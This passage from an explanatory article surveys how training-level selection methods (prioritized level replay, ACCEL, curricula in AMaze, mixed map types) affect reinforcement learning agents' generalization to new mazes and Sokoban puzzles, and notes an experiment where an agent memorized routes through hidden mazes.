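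Information may explain only part of the improvement. A player who searches a maze also visits more of its squares, so the network trains on correct moves from more places. Weltevrede and colleagues found a similar benefit when their agents explored before starting a task.

### Changing the training levels

LEEP, ExpGen and larger networks change the learner. Prioritized level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel proposed in 2021, instead changes how often the agent plays each of the 200 training levels. It favors levels where the critic's predictions have been furthest off, because the agent probably has the most left to learn there.

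This clearly helped in some other Procgen games but not in Maze, where the return on new levels was 5.5, about the same as PPO's. A likely reason is that a rule that fits all 200 mazes still fits them when their order changes. In the two-maze example, the agent could play the blue and green mazes in any order and still learn the color rule.

Level replay can help more when the generator keeps supplying new levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) compares such methods in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes through a small warehouse. Agents trained on random levels solved none of the eleven hand-designed test puzzles. Agents trained with level replay solved 47% on average, and those trained with ACCEL, which also makes small changes to useful levels, solved 62%. Some mistakes in Sokoban can't be undone, so these results may not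 apply to mazes.

*AMaze* (Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova, 2024) varied the difficulty of the training mazes. Its agents see only the current square and have to follow signs, some of which are misleading. One group trained directly on a single hard maze in four rotations. A second group moved from easy mazes to harder ones in ten stages. For a third group, a person chose the mazes and the most promising agents during training. The second and third groups did better in unfamiliar mazes, with median gains of 50% to 100% depending on the algorithm and the measure. They had also seen a larger number of different mazes than the first group, which could explain much of the gain.

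The mix of map types used in training can also matter. In *Beyond Specialization*, the robot policy trained on all four map generators reached its goal in 76.7% of new mazes, more than the policy trained only on mazes. The policy trained only on sparse maps without walls collided in 96.7% of mazes.

### No test with randomized rewards

Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor Zisselman and colleagues tested their methods with randomized rewards. Maze has only one reward, so reversing its sign in some levels would teach the agent to avoid the cheese there. A closer equivalent to the flipped diamonds and bombs would be to show the cheese in one place and give the reward in another place that is fixed for each level. ExpGen changes what the agent does when its ten policies disagree, but those policies learn by ordinary PPO, so they could probably still memorize such rewards.

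In their ExpGen study, Zisselman and colleagues came close to such a test with an ordinary recurrent agent. They hid the walls and the cheese, so the agent saw only its own position. After training on 128 mazes, it solved 85% of them but did no better in new mazes than before training. It had apparently learned to recognize each maze by which moves succeeded or failed, and then to follow a memorized route. An agent could have learned to search any of the hidden mazes by feeling its way along the walls, so they had a general solution, unlike the gridworld mazes with completely random signs.
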